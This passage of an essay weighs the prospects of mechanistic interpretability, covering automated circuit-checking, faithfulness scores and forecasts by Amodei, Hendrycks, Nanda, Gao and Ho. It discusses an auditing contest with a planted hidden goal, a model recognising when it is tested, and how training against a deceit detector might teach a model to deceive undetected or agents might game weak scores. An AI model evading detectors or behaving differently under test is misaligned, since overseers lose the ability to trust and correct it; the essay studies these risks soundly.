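Agents also investigate behaviour cheaply, at about one or two dollars per investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' work. In each investigation, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it changes the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. The team produced thousands of explanations this way, although they warn that many are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

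### Why checking is harder to automate

AI agents can produce explanations far faster than people can, but their explanations are more likely to contain a mistake when the circuit is larger. If an agent is right about each component 79% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get every component right in about 62% of circuits with two components, the average size in Khan and colleagues' tests, but in only 9% of circuits with ten. Without a reliable check, people couldn't tell which explanations were entirely correct.

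Agents that decompile old video games can work unattended because they can compile each function and check whether it matches the original. For circuits, the nearest substitute is a faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that the worse of two circuits can get the higher score. In one set of comparisons between circuits of the same size, all found by one automatic method, this happened 24.4% of the time when the replacements came from other inputs and 46.2% of the time when they were average values. The second figure is close to the 50% expected by chance.

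Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on published explanations. If an agent says that two components do the same job, researchers can exchange them and see whether the model still behaves the same way. This could show that the agent was wrong to group them together. But two components that do the same job could pass even if the agent has misdescribed that job.

More work could even make matters worse if it is aimed at passing a weak check. Training a natural language autoencoder is an automated search for descriptions that score well on reconstruction, and in Lek and colleagues' experiments, unsupported claims increased along with the score. Agents rewarded for high faithfulness scores might likewise learn to find circuits that score well but explain little.

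Karvonen and colleagues' experiments are less open to this problem, because each measures a change in the model's behaviour. They can show that renaming two variables stops Gemma from making a mistake. But they don't look inside the model, so they don't show how the names led to the mistake, and they can't rule out bad behaviour on a prompt that no agent has tried.

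## What interpretability researchers expect

Nobody can yet measure how much of a language model remains unexplained, so forecasts about interpretability depend heavily on the judgement of researchers in the field. They know things that published papers leave out, such as how many attempts failed and whether the work is getting easier. But many of them benefit if their forecasts are believed, and they often forecast different things.

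### Dates that can be checked

Amodei made one of the most specific forecasts in April 2025. He was ready to "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic also set itself the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027.

Amodei calls this an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for signs that it tends to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. This would require much less than full understanding, just as a radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain works.

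Amodei was hopeful because progress had been fast. By April 2025, researchers could trace a model's steps and identify millions of its concepts, neither of which anyone could do a year earlier. Anthropic had also run a contest in which one team trained a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that one team with a sparse autoencoder won so easily that its New York member had finished before colleagues on the West Coast started work. However, the flaw was a planted goal that a small part of the training data revealed. The teams could search that data, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search.

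As of December 2026, Anthropic has at most 13 months left to meet its goal. Amodei's recent essays suggest that he thinks much of the work remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed slowing AI development and argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Ball reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that interpretability is one of four areas Amodei thinks would benefit from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

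Amodei's warning about AI itself has held up better. In the 2025 essay, he described interpretability as in a race with AI's capabilities, and expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. By September 2026, he was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

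If AI would otherwise reach critical levels in 2027, one or two extra years would give researchers until 2028 or 2029, but the scan isn't expected before 2030. Amodei might answer that every advance in interpretability makes some problems easier to find, even if the scan is unfinished. AI systems could also do much of the research and bring the date forward. But anyone relying on the scan has to assume either that it will be ready early or that an unfinished version will be good enough.

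It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal, because nobody can count problems that everyone has missed. Anthropic could plant many kinds of fault and report what share its tools find, but planted faults may be unusually easy to detect. It could also record which faults people discover after release and check whether an earlier scan had found them. That would be a better test, though it would take longer and miss faults that stay hidden.

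### A decade of failure or a young field

A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published a reply in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade, and that people planning for AI safety should assume the field won't succeed.

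Much of their case is a list of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They looked convincing, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when layers of the network held random values, so they could hardly be showing what the network had learned. In 2021, other researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

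These cases are a good reason to distrust explanations based on a few striking examples. They are weaker evidence that future methods will fail, because researchers found the faults by testing the methods and can run the same tests on new ones. The claim of almost no returns is also out of date. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to find the faulty training data that made a model answer English questions in Russian. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that this method describes activations without revealing the mechanism, so it isn't the kind of research they were criticising.

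Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, thinks the field has barely started. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full-time, and that they have done so for only a few years. Even 150 people working for five years would do only 750 person-years of work. By comparison, more than 2,000 developers contributed to a single version of the Linux kernel, though many may have contributed very little.

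Ho shares Potts's view that complete access should make networks easier to study than organisms. Ho adds that researchers keep finding orderly structure that nobody designed. For instance, Goodfire's researchers could work out a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. But Ho accepts that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

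Hendrycks and Hiscott count the field's age from the first work on image networks, while Ho emphasises how few people have worked on the problem. Neither side specifies how much work would be a fair trial, so optimists and sceptics can always disagree about whether the field has had long enough.

### Terabytes, exceptions and guarantees

Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect failure on theoretical grounds. They regard large AI models as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect each other weakly and the whole behaves in ways that can't be seen in any single part. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule of air. People can't fully explain even their own choices, such as why they parked in one space rather than the one next to it.

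The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte. Explaining the model in a paragraph would therefore mean condensing it by a factor of about a billion. AI Frontiers suggests that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, this counts against a complete explanation that one person could hold in mind. It doesn't rule out a long explanation shared among many people, or a short explanation of one behaviour.

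Their point about exceptions is more serious, because a summary leaves out rare cases, and the most dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers who use it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. The comparison with weather gives this approach little support if Lillicrap and Kording are right that the parts of a network, unlike molecules of air, aren't interchangeable. Practical evidence supports the approach better. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, they compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations. This method is very close to representation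 engineering, and the researchers didn't need to understand any circuits to use it.

The same episode impressed the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems more directly relevant to safety. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field had been excited about near-complete understanding, but that this had been basically useless in this case, while subtracting the difference between two prompts had worked.

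The team gave several reasons for thinking near-complete reverse engineering is still far off. Superposition can spread a feature across several layers, and self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant errors, which show no sign of going away. Models that are readable by design, such as Gao's, show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with the most advanced ones. The task has also grown because models increasingly work through long exchanges in which they use tools and read the results, so explaining how they produce a single word covers only a small part of what they do. Even so, the team doesn't rule out achieving near-complete reverse engineering with more time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone else to give up.

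Nanda had described a similar change of mind to 80,000 Hours in July 2025. Four or five years earlier, Nanda had thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a model, and that this was unlikely to work but worth trying because so much would follow if it did. Nanda now sees a high chance that interpretability will be a "medium big deal", but no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want. To guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the remainder was too small to contain any deception. Nanda doesn't expect any other method to provide this guarantee, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

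Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, thinks detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to help people cope if they combine it with other safeguards. Anthropic was far below that level by Amodei's 2025 account, since 30 million features would be at most 3% of a billion concepts. The undetected 10% would matter more if it included the concepts a model uses to deceive people.

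Nanda is more encouraging about whether people can learn concepts that only a network has discovered. Researchers at DeepMind found chess problems that the company's program AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters couldn't. They then used AlphaZero to build a set of examples that taught the grandmasters one of its strategic concepts. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, said they had learned something new. This is direct evidence that people can learn at least one such concept. But Nanda knows of no other example, and thinks that this one took a lot of work and that chess is easier than most subjects.

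### Whether partial results add up

Gao defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month that DeepMind's team announced its change of strategy. Gao, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the benefits would be large enough to justify the attempt, but gives no date or probability and accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible".

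Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message provides a little information, and a programmer can misread the messages for a long time. A proper debugger shows the program's actual state, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A safety method that has worked so far may fail on a new system, and developers have a better chance of predicting whether it will if they know why it works.

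A commenter under Gao's post added that pragmatic methods become less useful when developers rely on them too heavily. Suppose a detector finds signs of deceit in a model's activations, and developers train the model until the detector finds none. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Someone who understood the cause of the deceit could correct it directly. The commenter thinks a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited.

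The case for such a long effort depends on whether partial results lead to further progress. Gao thinks they will, because people who had a readable version of GPT-1 would learn a great deal about making GPT-2 readable, and patterns that recur in small models could make larger ones quicker to explain. DeepMind's team, by contrast, suspects that networks contain some orderly structure, which explains the most important influences on their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks researchers' successes have come from the orderly part and that they have made little progress on the rest. If that is right, early successes are a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to explain.

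Researchers could test this by recording how much work each new model takes to explain, and whether the unexplained part shrinks as their tools improve. The evidence so far is mixed. Gao's small circuits are encouraging, but they come from models trained to be readable. The persistent errors of sparse autoencoders on ordinary models support DeepMind's view.

The two camps also measure progress differently. DeepMind's team wants to judge every method, including the ambitious ones, by its performance on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this rewards methods that beat simpler ones, which may not be the methods that produce understanding. The team thinks a task can test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. This is a reasonable answer, and Karvonen and colleagues later used a similar test.

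These researchers disagree less about what is possible than the titles of their work suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott think an MRI for AI "would surely be useful", as long as nobody expects it to trace a thought neuron by neuron, and Amodei's forecast doesn't require that. Gao and DeepMind's team both leave open whether full understanding is possible. They disagree more about how to use the time available. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team looks for work that will be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expected human-level AI to take much longer could accept everything the team says about the obstacles and still choose Gao's approach.

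### How far to trust the forecasts

People who work on interpretability mostly chose it because they thought it could succeed. Nanda had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, found this "extremely depressing", and joined the field after seeing Olah's work on image models. Most people who saw the same work and remained doubtful would have gone into something else, so a poll of interpretability researchers would probably be too optimistic. For the same reason, when someone like Nanda gives up the hope that drew them in, it is significant evidence that the outlook has got worse. The 2025 article is weaker evidence, because Hendrycks had criticised the field for years and his opinion has changed less.

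Several of the forecasters also have interests at stake. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers want explanations for decisions. Goodfire's business depends on interpretability being useful, and Hendrycks was recommending an approach he had helped create. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the forecasters' arguments than to their confidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

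Their opinions are also not independent. Amodei and Ho both thank Chris Olah and Tom McGrath, a researcher at Goodfire, for help with their essays, and Gao thanks Nanda for comments on a draft. Any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

The best way to judge forecasters is by their past forecasts, but interpretability researchers have published few that anyone could score. DeepMind's team reports having predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar requests better than simpler detectors, which turned out to be mostly false. Pessimists have been wrong too. Amodei recalls that for decades, the conventional wisdom was that nobody could look inside a neural network and make sense of it, but researchers have since explained many individual mechanisms. The director of ARC gave odds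 on ARC's main bet but set no date for settling it. Outsiders could fairly judge whether Anthropic meets its 2027 goal if the company announced in advance which problems would count and how it would look for the ones its tools had missed.
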